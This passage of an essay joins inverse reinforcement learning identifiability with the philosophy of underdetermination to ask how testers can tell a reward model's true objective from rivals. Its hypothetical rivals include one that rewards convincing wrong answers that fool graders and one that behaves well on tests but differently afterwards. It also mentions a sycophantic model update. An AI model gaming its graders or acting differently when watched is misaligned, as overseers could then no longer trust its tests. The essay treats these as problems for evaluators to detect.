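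The tester can also work backwards from the robot's choices to its rewards. Let $d$ be the reward for going straight to the finish, $m$ the reward for going to the warehouse and $e$ the reward for the final delivery from there. The robot's choices reveal how much more the warehouse route is worth than the direct one, $m + \gamma e - d$, which is 2.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and −1 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.4e = 3.2$, so $e$ is 8 and $m - d$ is −5. The tester cannot find $m$ and $d$ separately, because adding the same number to both would not change the robot's choices at any discount factor. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general pattern, in which a rival reward fits the behaviour in both environments if it is a shaped version of the true reward in each.

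This leftover freedom is the same as model C's. The robot passes through the depot once, whatever it does, so a bonus for being there can't change its behaviour. The rank condition fails here, but it would hold if the robot could also return from the warehouse to the depot, because the bonus would then give it a reason to go back.

Two environments can satisfy the condition but be too similar to be of much practical use. If the tester's estimate of one lead is off by 0.1, the estimate of $e$ is off by 0.25 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 10 when they are 0.9 and 0.89. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank misleading, and they give a stricter condition that allows for such errors.

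### When the reward depends on the next state

The two-environment theorems assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this assumption hides part of the ambiguity. Suppose that in the robot's second environment the discount factor is still 0.9, but the road to the warehouse is closed half the time, and when it is closed the robot gives up and finishes with nothing. Under the original reward, setting out for the warehouse is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 8 = 3.6 and the direct route is worth 5, so the warehouse route has a lead of −1.4.

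If the shaped reward depends only on the action, it still gives 7 for setting out. Setting out is then worth 7 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−2) = 6.1, compared with 3 for the direct route. The robot would set out with probability 0.96 under the shaped reward and 0.20 under the original, so the new environment separates the two rewards.

If the shaped reward also depends on where the robot ends up, it is 7 for reaching the warehouse and −2 for finding the road closed. Setting out is then worth 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, which is again 1.4 less than the direct route, so the robot's behaviour doesn't distinguish the two rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell's result holds in every environment with the same discount factor, so changing only the transition probabilities can never reveal this kind of shaping. Changing the discount factor can, as the robot's choices at 0.5 showed.

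Redistribution is different because each new set of odds gives the tester another average. In the earlier example, only rewards of 0 and 2 give averages of 1 at even odds and 0.2 at the new odds. If the action could lead to three next states, the tester would need three sufficiently different sets of odds. Even then, the tester can learn from behaviour only how the averages compare with the alternatives, and so also needs a fixed point of comparison.

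### Choosing the environments

A tester who can design environments learns more than one who cannot. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that behaviour in several suitably chosen environments can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to positive rescaling and an added constant. This holds even for an agent that always acts optimally and so makes no mistakes to learn from.

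The coin-toss example shows why it helps to let the tester choose the odds. Its two reward functions scored the three outcomes 3, 2 and 0, and 3, 1 and 0. Instead of a fair coin, the tester can offer a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with any chosen probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. A system that maximises the first function switches to the gamble when $p$ exceeds 2/3, and one that maximises the second switches when $p$ exceeds 1/3. Ten offers at $p = 0.9$ would teach the tester no more than one, but by halving the remaining range of $p$ each time, the tester can find the switching point to within about 0.001 in ten choices.

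Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents in different environments is enough to identify the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes by its own rules whatever the agent does. For example, a bonus for every moment of north wind changes the agent's total reward but gives it no reason to act differently. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent in a random direction at each step. Observing agents in environments with different winds narrowed down the reward but never identified it, and observing more than four agents did not narrow it further.

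When a system answers whatever it receives, its answers don't affect which question comes next, so the question plays the same role as the wind. Under those conditions, no new set of questions, however unusual, will separate model C from model A.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can remove some of this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while outside factors change its productivity. With 400 states and two environments, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, so the reward was not identifiable. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and investment), the same two environments determined it exactly. A tester could likewise assume that a reward model's score depends only on correctness and persuasiveness. That assumption would exclude model C without any test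 having ruled it out.

A reward that a tester cannot identify may still be good enough for the next environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two environments leads to an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing an agent in the third would not narrow down the candidate rewards any further. In the wind experiment, a reward learned from four agents was wrong but still produced the right policy under a wind it had not been fitted to. For the firm, behaviour at two low levels of uncertainty about productivity, 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict behaviour at 0.6. By the theorem, if all the remaining candidates lead to the same policy in an environment, a tester can safely use any of them there but needs a different environment to tell them apart.

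These results assume exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically instead, giving a reward after $t$ steps a weight such as $1/(1+t)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone considering a gym membership. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the later benefits have a reward of 30. Beforehand, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. Skalse and Abate show that even a tester with the right model of how such agents decide generally can't learn enough about the reward from their behaviour to identify the correct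 optimal policy. A wrong model adds further errors.

### Rivals, or one objective in two notations?

If no permitted test can separate model C from model A, the two may describe the same objective. C's offsets could be just a difference in notation, like the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same temperature.

Norton (2003) makes a general argument of this kind about scientific theories in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* Proving that two theories have the same observable consequences requires a manageable description of those consequences, which normally has to use the theories' own central concepts. A proof short enough for a journal article therefore has to show that the concepts of one theory correspond to those of the other. If one theory has an extra part with no counterpart in the other, its predictions don't depend on that part, which may well represent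 nothing real. So the easier it is to prove two theories equivalent, the more reason there is to suspect that they are the same theory.

Norton's examples include Lorentz's theory of electrodynamics, which makes the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity but adds an ether with a true state of rest. Any state of steady motion could be the true state of rest, and no observation favours one over another, so most physicists concluded that the true state of rest corresponds to nothing real. Norton claims only that nobody can rule out that such pairs are variants of one theory. Norton doesn't claim that everyone must accept the argument, and Lorentz himself continued to insist that his theory was different and correct.

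Model C fits this description well. The proof that it agrees with A takes one line, since $k$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Model C would predict the same choices between answers to one question with any other value of $k$, just as Lorentz's theory is compatible with any choice of rest frame.

Norton treats another kind of example differently. A geology in which the world began in 4004 BC, complete with fossils, matches every observation, but only because its predictions are copied from the ordinary geology it contradicts. Norton argues that the fossils support the ordinary account and not its imitation. A similar case in reward learning is a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the system has been seen to do and 0 for anything else. It fits any consistent behaviour because it is a copy of that behaviour. Unlike the imitation geology, it makes its own predictions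 in a new environment. For the robot, it predicts the warehouse route at every discount factor, whereas the original reward predicts the direct route when the discount factor is 0.5.

Magnus (2003) shows in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals* that it is difficult to decide in general when two theories are the same. Swapping the words "electron" and "proton" throughout physics seems to give the old theory in an odd vocabulary. The philosopher W. V. Quine proposed that two formulations express one theory if they have the same empirical consequences and a translation of their terms turns one into the other. He applied this test to two cosmologies, one with infinite space and one with finite space in which objects shrink as they move away from the centre. Magnus objects that the finite cosmology has a unique central point, which has no counterpart in the infinite one.

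Leaving the decision to scientists doesn't settle the matter either. In 1926 Schrödinger and Eckart published results meant to show that the two existing versions of quantum mechanics, wave mechanics and matrix mechanics, were equivalent. Magnus draws on later work by F. A. Muller, who concluded that they were not equivalent at the time. In the original wave mechanics, an electron's charge spread out in space, so a small detector should have registered only part of it. Matrix mechanics made no such prediction, so an experiment could in principle have separated two theories that physicists had already declared equivalent.

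Magnus concludes that we can address underdetermination without first defining when two formulations are the same theory. They are different theories if some evidence can separate them. If no evidence can, and nothing important depends on which one we choose, it doesn't matter whether they are different. For reward functions, whether the choice matters depends on how developers will use them.

Two reward functions that produce the same policy in one environment can produce different behaviour when a developer reuses them in another. Suppose a developer trains one policy on reward model A and another on C, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The offset $k$ shifts the score of every answer to a question equally, so the best policy is the same for both models. The developer then uses the models as filters that release any answer with a score of at least 1. Model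 A releases correct answers and blocks wrong ones. With the earlier offsets of 5 for the physics question and −3 for the history question, model C releases both physics answers, including the wrong one, and blocks both history answers, including the correct one.

The comparison with Lorentz's ether fails here because $k$ makes a difference in some uses, while the ether's state of rest makes none in any experiment. Norton's argument gives a good reason to treat A and C as one hypothesis about a system that will only ever answer the questions it receives, but not about one that may later choose its own questions or whose scores a developer may use for something else.

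Even the constant that the identification theorems leave open can affect how much better one route is than another. The theorems assume that episodes never end, so a constant reward per step adds the same total to every path. If rewards stop at the finish, adding 3 to each of the delivery robot's steps makes the direct route worth 8 and the two-step warehouse route worth 12.9. The warehouse route's lead grows from 2.2 to 4.9 because the robot collects the bonus twice on that route.

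Rescaling is a better candidate. A Boltzmann-rational system with doubled rewards and half the $\beta$ makes the same choices in every environment, so no behavioural test can distinguish it from the original. As descriptions of behaviour, the original and rescaled versions are as close to one theory in two notations as reward functions get. But if a developer trains a new policy on the doubled reward without changing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the new policy will move further than one trained on the original reward.

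## The empirical-equivalence thesis and its time-relative form

Rescaling any reward function produces a rival that no behavioural test can separate from it. Some philosophers have claimed that every scientific theory has such rivals, with exactly the same observable consequences. If this claim, the empirical-equivalence thesis, is true, observation alone can never show which theory is correct. A weaker, time-relative form is that at any given time, every theory has some rival that the tests then available cannot separate from it, though the rival may change over time. For learned objectives, only the stronger claim implies that some rivals will survive every future test.

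### Newton's universe at rest and in motion

Quine raised the possibility in 1975 for whole "systems of the world", meaning everything a person believes about nature. He wrote, "Surely there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways." Kyle Stanford comments in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which accompanies his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that Quine asserts this without a separate argument. Quine already believed that people can always revise their beliefs in several ways to fit a surprising observation, and on that view each possible revision is a rival theory.

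Bas van Fraassen gave a more definite example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed background in which every object is either moving or at rest. As Acuña explains in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, van Fraassen combined Newton's laws with different claims about how fast the solar system's centre of gravity moves through this background. Newton himself thought it was at rest. Any other constant velocity $v$ leads to the same observations, and the reason is visible in the equation for bodies that attract one another:

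$$m_i\,\ddot{x}_i = \sum_{j\neq i} G\,m_i m_j\,\frac{x_j-x_i}{|x_j-x_i|^3}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of body $i$ in absolute space, $m_i$ is its mass and $\ddot{x}_i$ is its acceleration. Setting the whole universe in motion at constant velocity $v$ adds $vt$ to every position. The left side stays the same because constant velocity adds no acceleration, and the right side stays the same because $vt$ cancels when one position is subtracted from another. A universe at rest and one moving at 10,000 km per second therefore have the same orbits and eclipses.

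Van Fraassen used the example to support constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories whose claims about observable things are all true. The Newtonian universes meet this standard equally well, so a constructive empiricist doesn't have to choose between them.

Acuña objects that the example reveals a fault in Newton's theory, not a real choice between rivals. Like the state of rest in Lorentz's ether, the absolute velocity plays no part in any prediction and probably represents nothing physical. Physicists have since removed it by restating the theory in neo-Newtonian space-time. In Newton's absolute space, it makes sense to ask whether a ball is where it was a minute ago. In neo-Newtonian space-time, that question has no answer until someone names an object or a frame of reference for comparison, so all velocities are relative. Acceleration still doesn't depend on such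 a choice. The ball's average acceleration is the difference in velocity between two steadily moving frames, one matching its motion at the start of the minute and the other at the end, divided by the time.

Developers can treat model C the same way, using EPIC's standard form to remove the offset $k$. Stanford cautions in the notes that such a reformulation may not always exist. But even without one, a single example from mathematical physics would be weak evidence that every theory has permanent rivals.

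A rival that need only fit the existing data is much easier to find. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls such a rival "data equivalent", and reserves "empirically equivalent" for theories that share all their observational consequences. He credits the physicist Pierre Duhem with showing that every accepted theory has data-equivalent rivals, but sees no reason to think the evidence supports those rivals as well as it supports the accepted theory. Models B, C and D are all data equivalent to A. Only C is also empirically equivalent to A, and only for a system that never chooses between questions.

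### Laudan and Leplin's argument

Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, argued against the thesis from three premises they considered familiar and fairly uncontroversial. Showing that two theories are empirically equivalent requires knowing their observational consequences, and the premises imply that these consequences change as science develops.

One premise is that what counts as observable depends on current knowledge and technology. Better instruments and methods often let scientists observe things they had previously known only from theory. Van Fraassen's own account allows for some change of this kind. According to *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, he counts a thing as observable relative to a community, so it can become observable when the community's powers of observation grow.

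Another premise is that theories usually need auxiliary assumptions to yield predictions. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, illustrates Laudan and Leplin's reasoning with the theory that every region of the Earth's surface was once at a very different latitude and longitude. This theory predicts that old iron-bearing rocks in a region point to the magnetic pole differently from younger ones, but only if rocks are assumed to keep the magnetic direction they had when they formed. Laudan and Leplin distinguish the few consequences, if any, that a theory has by itself from the larger group it has with auxiliary assumptions. Scientists mostly test theories through the larger group, so a comparison of theories has to include it.

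The remaining premise is that these auxiliary assumptions are unstable. Scientists find new ones, which lead to new predictions, and reject old ones, along with the predictions that depended on them. For instance, if geologists discovered that the magnetic pole had wandered widely, a change in the magnetic direction of the rocks would no longer show that the land had moved.

Both kinds of change have affected Newton's universes. Nineteenth-century physicists assumed that light travels at a fixed speed through an ether. If the ether is at rest in absolute space, the time light takes to cover a given distance on Earth should depend on the light's direction and the Earth's speed through absolute space. Measurements should then differ between universes with different absolute velocities. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of direction in 1887 and did not find it, and physicists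 later abandoned the ether assumption. Without it, we should again expect the same measurements in all of Newton's universes.

Laudan and Leplin conclude that any finding of equivalence is "contextual and defeasible", meaning it is relative to the state of science at the time and later developments can overturn it. They don't deny that some theories have equivalent rivals, but they think philosophers must show this case by case. They also argue that evidence can support one of two equivalent theories more than the other, which is a separate objection to drawing sceptical conclusions from equivalence.

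### The premises applied to learned objectives

The premise about observation applies more to policies than to reward models. Testers can learn more about a policy by recording more of its behaviour, such as how often it makes each choice and not just which option it prefers. But no behavioural test can reveal a difference that has no effect on behaviour. With a reward model, testers can already read the score for any input they choose, so they lack only the right inputs, which better instruments won't supply.

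The premise about auxiliary assumptions fits very well. Model B predicts nothing about a pair of answers until the tester assumes which one will convince the grader. Suppose the tester learns that the grader tends to believe any answer that cites a source. Model B now predicts that a wrong answer with an invented source will usually beat a correct but unconvincing one, a prediction the tester could not have derived before. If the grader turns out to look up the sources, Model B no longer makes this prediction, and the test result stops counting against either model.

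Model C is a harder case for Laudan and Leplin because comparing answers to the same question can't reveal its offset, whatever we discover about the question or the grader. They accept that logically equivalent theories always have the same consequences, but A and C are not logically equivalent, because they differ in which of two answers to different questions they rank higher.

The proof that A and C agree still relies on the auxiliary assumption that choices depend only on the difference between two scores. Suppose instead that a system chose each answer with a probability proportional to its score. With an offset of 5, C would give the correct answer a probability of 7/12, or 0.58, and A would give it 1. Then 88 wins in 100 would rule out A and favour an offset of about 0.3. So the equivalence of A and C is defeasible in principle, as Laudan and Leplin claim, but it is much more stable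 than the equivalence of A and B, which one new pair of answers can end.

### A rival at every time and a rival for all time

A defender of the thesis can accept all of this and adopt the time-relative form. Even if each equivalence eventually ends, a theory always faces a challenge if it has some equivalent rival whenever people are deciding whether to believe it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanford describes this as a natural response to Laudan and Leplin, without attributing it to a particular philosopher. André Kukla criticised Laudan and Leplin's argument in *Analysis* in 1993, and they replied that year in "Determination Undeterred".

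In 1991, Laudan and Leplin questioned whether equivalence at a particular time is well defined. Later findings may change how well today's evidence supports an auxiliary assumption, so it may be unclear even now which predictions a theory makes. This is less of a problem for learned objectives, because a tester can list the available tests and the auxiliary assumptions and work out exactly which objectives predict the same test results under those assumptions. The assumptions may be wrong, but the list of remaining rivals still follows from them.

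The two forms of the thesis differ in the order of their quantifiers, the words "every" and "some". Let $E_t(T,T')$ mean that $T'$ is a rival to theory $T$ that the tests available at time $t$ cannot separate from it. For a given theory $T$, the two claims are

$$\text{time-relative: } \forall t\,\exists T'\; E_t(T,T') \qquad\qquad \text{permanent: } \exists T'\,\forall t\; E_t(T,T').$$

The permanent claim implies the time-relative one, but the reverse does not follow. A hospital may have a doctor on duty at every hour without any one doctor always being on duty.

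Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Claims of Science*, gives an example in which the time-relative claim is true and the permanent one is false. Mathematicians are calculating π and treat every real number as a possible value. After any finite amount of work, they know only that π lies in a small interval, which still contains infinitely many candidates. But further calculation eventually rules out every candidate except π. For example, 22/7 matches π to two decimal places and differs at the third, while 355/113 matches it to six and differs at the seventh.

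For each future day $d$, we can define a reward model $D_d$, similar to D, that scores answers as A does, except on questions that quote a genuine news report from day $d$ or later, where it scores them as B does. Nobody can write such a question before day $d$, because the report doesn't exist yet. Once it does, a tester can quote it in a question that has a convincing wrong answer and an unconvincing correct one. That test separates $D_d$ from A, but it doesn't separate A from the models with later dates. So on every day there are reward models that no available test can separate from A, although each of them will become testable.

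These models are versions of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which Stanford explains with doughnuts. A doughnut is "schmelicious" if it is delicious when made and eaten before 2028 and inedible otherwise. Every good doughnut eaten so far fits both "all doughnuts are delicious" and "all doughnuts are schmelicious", but the first one eaten in 2028 will distinguish the two claims.

The time-relative claim isn't true of every system. Suppose a system can receive $N$ different pairs of answers and always makes the same choice when given the same pair. There are $2^N$ possible complete records of its choices, and each new test rules out half of those that remain, so $2^{N-n}$ are left after $n$ tests. With 20 pairs, 20 tests leave only one record, which rules out every rival that would choose differently on any of these pairs. With a million pairs, 1,000 tests still leave $2^{999{,}000}$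 records. A simple controller could have few enough pairs to test them all, but a language model that accepts long questions always has too many.

Stanford describes a similar result about curves. Infinitely many pass through any finite set of points, and each further point excludes infinitely many and leaves infinitely many others. He adds that little follows from this about science, because scientists rarely choose between theories just by fitting curves to points. The same caution applies to the count of records, because most of the $2^{999{,}000}$ records are arbitrary lists of choices that don't correspond to any objective a tester has reason to consider.

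### Rivals made by recipe

Some defenders of the thesis have tried to prove that every theory has equivalent rivals by showing how to construct them. Stanford discusses three constructions that Kukla proposed in 1996. For any theory $T$, one rival says that everything $T$ implies about observable things is true but $T$ itself is false. Another says that the world follows $T$ whenever anyone is observing it and follows some incompatible theory the rest of the time. A third says that powerful beings manipulate our experience so that $T$ appears true. If these count as rivals, every theory has permanent rivals, which is more than the time-relative form requires.

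Stanford objects that the recipes only repeat Descartes's worry that an evil demon might be deceiving us. That worry applies equally to the belief that there is a table in the room, so it doesn't raise a special problem for scientific theories. Laudan and Leplin question whether a rival that keeps only a theory's observable consequences could yield the same new predictions that scientists draw from the full theory when they learn new auxiliary facts.

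The comparison with the demon does not apply to recipes that start from a particular theory, like van Fraassen's. Stanford objects that these recipes add a claim for which the theory itself implies there can be no evidence. A sensible supporter of the theory can leave that claim out, and if one of the rivals were true, most of what the supporter believed would still be true.

Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give rivals that nobody has constructed. Most think the mere possibility of a rival is no reason to suspend belief, a view Stanford represents with Philip Kitcher's reply, "give us a rival explanation". John Earman thinks a few real examples are enough to cause concern, since perhaps only a lack of imagination stops us from finding more. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* attacks a related step in the sceptical argument. It argues that even if it is logically possible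 to keep a theory whatever the evidence, it does not follow that doing so is reasonable.

One of Kukla's recipes is more plausible for trained systems than for planets, because planets don't react to astronomers. A trained system responds to its inputs, which may differ between tests and ordinary use. To score answers like A during tests and like B elsewhere, a system would only need to respond to that difference. The rival is then an ordinary hypothesis about which input features affect the system's behaviour, and testers may be able to vary those features.

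A tester therefore needs a way to decide which of the remaining rivals are serious. One reasonable requirement is an account of how training could have produced the rival. Model B easily meets it. When a developer trains a reward model on the choices of graders who can be fooled, the graders will sometimes choose convincing wrong answers, so the training data favours B over A on those questions. A version of D that changes its scoring whenever a question contains the word "heliotrope" meets the requirement only if there is a reason for the connection, such as someone having planted it in the training data.

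Testers may not understand training well enough to recognise every serious rival, and the requirement would exclude any rival whose origins nobody can yet explain. Before anyone had seen a robot hold its gripper in front of the camera, a tester might have dismissed that possibility as contrived.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

Stanford thinks that science faces a serious problem of underdetermination that doesn't depend on equivalent theories. He starts from what Lawrence Sklar called transient underdetermination, in which theories make different predictions but the evidence collected so far supports them about equally. A single case is harmless, since the next experiment may decide it. Transient underdetermination becomes a problem if it is recurrent, meaning that there is probably at least one such rival whenever scientists have to decide whether to believe a theory.

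Stanford draws his evidence from the history of science. Mechanics, for example, moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and then to the modern ones. At each stage, the evidence that seemed to support the accepted theory also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford argues that this happened repeatedly in virtually every scientific field, so today's theories probably have unconceived rivals too. He accepts that today's theories have better support than any rivals scientists have produced, and that history provides only fallible evidence about unconceived ones.

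The three claims concern different kinds of rival, as the four reward models illustrate.

| Claim | What the rival agrees with | Can later tests remove it? | Example of a rival to model A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empirical-equivalence thesis | Every possible observation | No | C, for a system that never chooses its question |
| Time-relative form | Every test available at the time | Yes, if new tests become available | $D_d$, before day $d$ |
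| Recurrent transient underdetermination | The evidence collected so far | Yes, perhaps with tests that are already available | B, before anyone tries a convincing wrong answer |

Schuler and Severo reach a similar verdict on a wider group of underdetermination claims. They consider the strongest claims mere conjectures. They find the weaker ones more plausible and accept them as evidence that scientific theories systematically have unknown alternatives, but not as grounds for giving up belief in scientific theories generally.

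Testers of trained systems are in one way worse off than Stanford's scientists, because even the rivals they have thought of may fit the evidence equally well, as models B, C and D do. But testers can often fix this quickly. A physicist may wait decades for an instrument, but a tester who has done the harder work of thinking of a rival like B can write the decisive pair of answers in an afternoon.

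It is hard to say how often testers fail to think of the right rival. In many published cases, a system turned out to pursue an unexpected goal, as with the agent that went to the end of the level and ignored the coin. These cases are known because someone eventually noticed the goal's effect on behaviour, or because researchers designed the experiment to produce that goal. Estimating how common such goals are would also require counting the systems for which the testers' first hypothesis held up and those whose unexpected goals nobody has found. Stanford's historical argument suggests that testers should expect some surprises, but it doesn't provide a rate.

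### Whether the answer comes in time

In *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, Acuña and Dieks (2013) agree with the core of Laudan and Leplin's reasoning but think it proves less than Laudan and Leplin claimed. It shows that science has tools that may eventually end a deadlock between theories, but not that they will. Acuña and Dieks therefore regard equivalence as an ordinary scientific problem that researchers have to work on case by case, not one that philosophers can solve in general.

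Acuña and Dieks apply this to Lorentz's ether theory and Einstein's special relativity, the pair that Norton also discusses. They think the example supports both Laudan and Leplin's approach and their own more cautious reading of it. The deadlock ended in Einstein's favour, but the logical relation between the theories did not guarantee that it would.

Light remained available for study however long the dispute between Lorentz and Einstein lasted, but a developer may replace a trained system before testers have finished with it. Evidence that would eventually separate two objectives may therefore come too late. Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials a day and never see a disagreement. They would need 3 million trials, or 300 days, to bound the rate of disagreement at one in a million. If the developer retrains the system every 90 days, they get only 900,000 trials on each version,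 which gives a bound of about 3.3 in a million.

Combining the trials from several versions requires the auxiliary assumption that retraining did not change the objective. That assumption can fail, as it may have when OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. A rival that testers had ruled out for one version can then become possible again for the next, a form of recurrent underdetermination that Stanford's history of science doesn't include.

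The tests themselves do carry over. Once someone has written a pair of answers that separates B from A, testers can use it on every later version, provided the same kind of answer still convinces the grader. A few such pairs provide a lot of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a set of results $E$ changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

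If the correct answer wins against a convincing wrong one, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.3. Three such wins in a row on independent pairs raise them about 400-fold. So retraining need not leave testers permanently behind on rivals they already know how to test.

The same rule shows why a long record of clean tests may leave the probability of D unchanged. When a result is equally probable under A and D, the factor is 1 and the odds between them don't change. If D starts with a probability of 5% and A with the other 95%, they still have those probabilities after a thousand such results.

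A developer still has to decide whether to release the system. Suppose that release has a value of 10 if the system follows A and −200 if it follows D, and that holding it back has a value of 0. Release is then better only if the probability of D is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. Repeating the old tests cannot move the probability from 5% to below that threshold. The developer would need other evidence about D, such as a test that separates the two models, or could reduce the possible loss by restricting how people use the system.

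Van Fraassen's more modest aim does not avoid this decision. Believing that a theory is right about everything observable still goes beyond the evidence, because a theory that fits every observation so far may be wrong about future ones. Stanford notes that many critics have raised this objection to constructive empiricism. It also applies to a developer who might say that a system's real objective doesn't matter as long as its behaviour is acceptable. Models A and D both fit the behaviour observed so far, but they differ about future behaviour.

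Delaying a release is useful only if a test that separates the rival models will become available. If the developer has reason to suspect a change triggered by news from next March, postponing the release until April would allow a direct test. If news from any future date could trigger the change, a test in April would rule out only one more of the $D_d$ models, and the developer would face the same decision about the rest.

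## How the verdict depends on auxiliary assumptions

When correct answers beat convincing wrong ones three times, the odds of model A against model B rise about 400-fold, but only if the wrong answers did convince the grader. If the grader found the correct answers more convincing, B would have predicted the same three wins. A mistaken auxiliary assumption can therefore make a result count against the wrong objective.

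### Duhem's problem

Pierre Duhem argued that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis by itself. Magnus (2005), in *Background Theories and Total Science*, illustrates this with an old argument for a round Earth, which Copernicus also used. As a ship sails away, its hull disappears from view before its mast. The argument assumes that light travels in straight lines, in which case an observer on the shore of a flat sea should see both or neither. If the Earth were flat and light sagged slightly towards the surface, light from the hull would run into the water while light from the mast reached the shore, so the hull would still disappear first.

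Let $O$ be the observation and $L_1, L_2, \dots$ the assumptions about light and everything else the argument needs. Logic gives only

$$(O \wedge L_1 \wedge L_2 \wedge \dots) \rightarrow \text{the Earth is round}.$$

After seeing the mast without the hull, the observer knows that the Earth is round if all the assumptions are true.

One of Duhem's examples is Foucault's measurement of the speed of light. The theory that light consists of fast particles predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted the reverse. Light turned out to be faster in air. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem argued that at least one of the assumptions behind the particle theory's prediction must be wrong, but that the experiment did not show which.

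When a prediction fails, scientists have no fixed rule for deciding whether the theory or an auxiliary assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They also tried to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, Vulcan, but this failed, and Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained them satisfactorily.

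Duhem thought that scientists' "good sense" would guide them in such cases. According to the encyclopedia entry, this probably doesn't help much, since the same strategy worked for one planet and failed for the other. Magnus is more optimistic. He reads Duhem as showing that logic alone doesn't settle the choice, which is a problem only for someone who demands certainty. Good sense may be too vague to prevent long disputes, but new evidence can still end them.

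A tester can calculate how much a doubtful assumption weakens the evidence. Suppose the tester is 80% sure that the wrong answers are the ones that convince the grader, and thinks that otherwise the correct answers do. Model B then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.27. One win raises the odds of A against B by a factor of 3.2 instead of 7.3. If the tester could be wrong about each pair independently, three wins would raise the odds about 34-fold. But if the tester has misunderstood what convinces this grader in general, the same mistake affects every pair, and $n$ wins raise the odds by a factor of

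$$\frac{0.88^n}{0.8\times 0.12^n + 0.2\times 0.88^n}.$$

This is already almost 5 after three wins and can never exceed 5, so more pairs of the same kind add almost nothing while the tester still doubts the grader. Studying the grader can help more, because a tester who becomes 99% sure of the assumption raises the limit to 100.

### An agent walks past a coin

Inferring an objective from a policy requires more auxiliary assumptions than inferring one from a reward model, because a policy's behaviour depends not only on the system's objective but also on what it perceives, what it believes, what it can do and how it chooses. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent wants coins, and the agent walks to an exit, passing a coin that lies two steps to the side of its route.

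The agent might want coins more than an early arrival, want them less, be indifferent to them, or dislike them. It might see that it can take the coin, fail to notice it, or believe that the coin is stuck to the floor. It might consider any detour, or only detours of one step. The agent's walk rules out only one of these 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, the one in which the agent wants coins more than an early arrival, sees that it can take this one, and considers any detour.

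The table lists six of the combinations that fit, with a further test for each.

| Attitude to coins | Perception | Planning | Further test | Result that would remove the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent | Sees the coin | Any detour | Offer two equally short routes, one with a coin, and swap sides between trials | The agent keeps choosing the route with the coin |
| Wants them | Does not notice it | Any detour | Hang a coin on whichever of two doors is unlocked | The agent goes straight to the unlocked door |
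| Wants them | Thinks it is stuck | Any detour | Let the agent watch someone pick up the coin and put it back | The agent still walks past |
| Wants them | Sees the coin | One step only | Put the coin one step from the route | The agent still walks past |
| Wants them less than an early arrival | Sees the coin | Any detour | Keep the exit shut until a fixed time | The agent waits at the exit without fetching the coin |
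| Dislikes them | Sees the coin | Any detour | Put the coin on the direct route | The agent picks up the coin instead of walking round it |

These tests have auxiliary assumptions too. The door test works only if the agent wants to get through the door, and even an agent that passes it might overlook coins on the floor. The order of the tests also matters. If the agent walks past a coin one step away, it may not have noticed it. A tester who already knows that the agent notices coins on floors can rule that out and treat the result as evidence against short-sighted planning.

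Different objectives can also produce the same behaviour when paired with different beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker player called Alice who has a strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the player with the better cards. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think he holds the two cards, based on his confidence. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. Showing Alice that Bob had a weaker hand would separate the two explanations, because she would then call only if she wanted the money.

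### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

No test that only moves the coins can rule out an agent that wants coins but always chooses the option it rates lowest. Wherever the tester puts the coins, this agent behaves exactly like one that dislikes coins and always chooses the option it rates highest.

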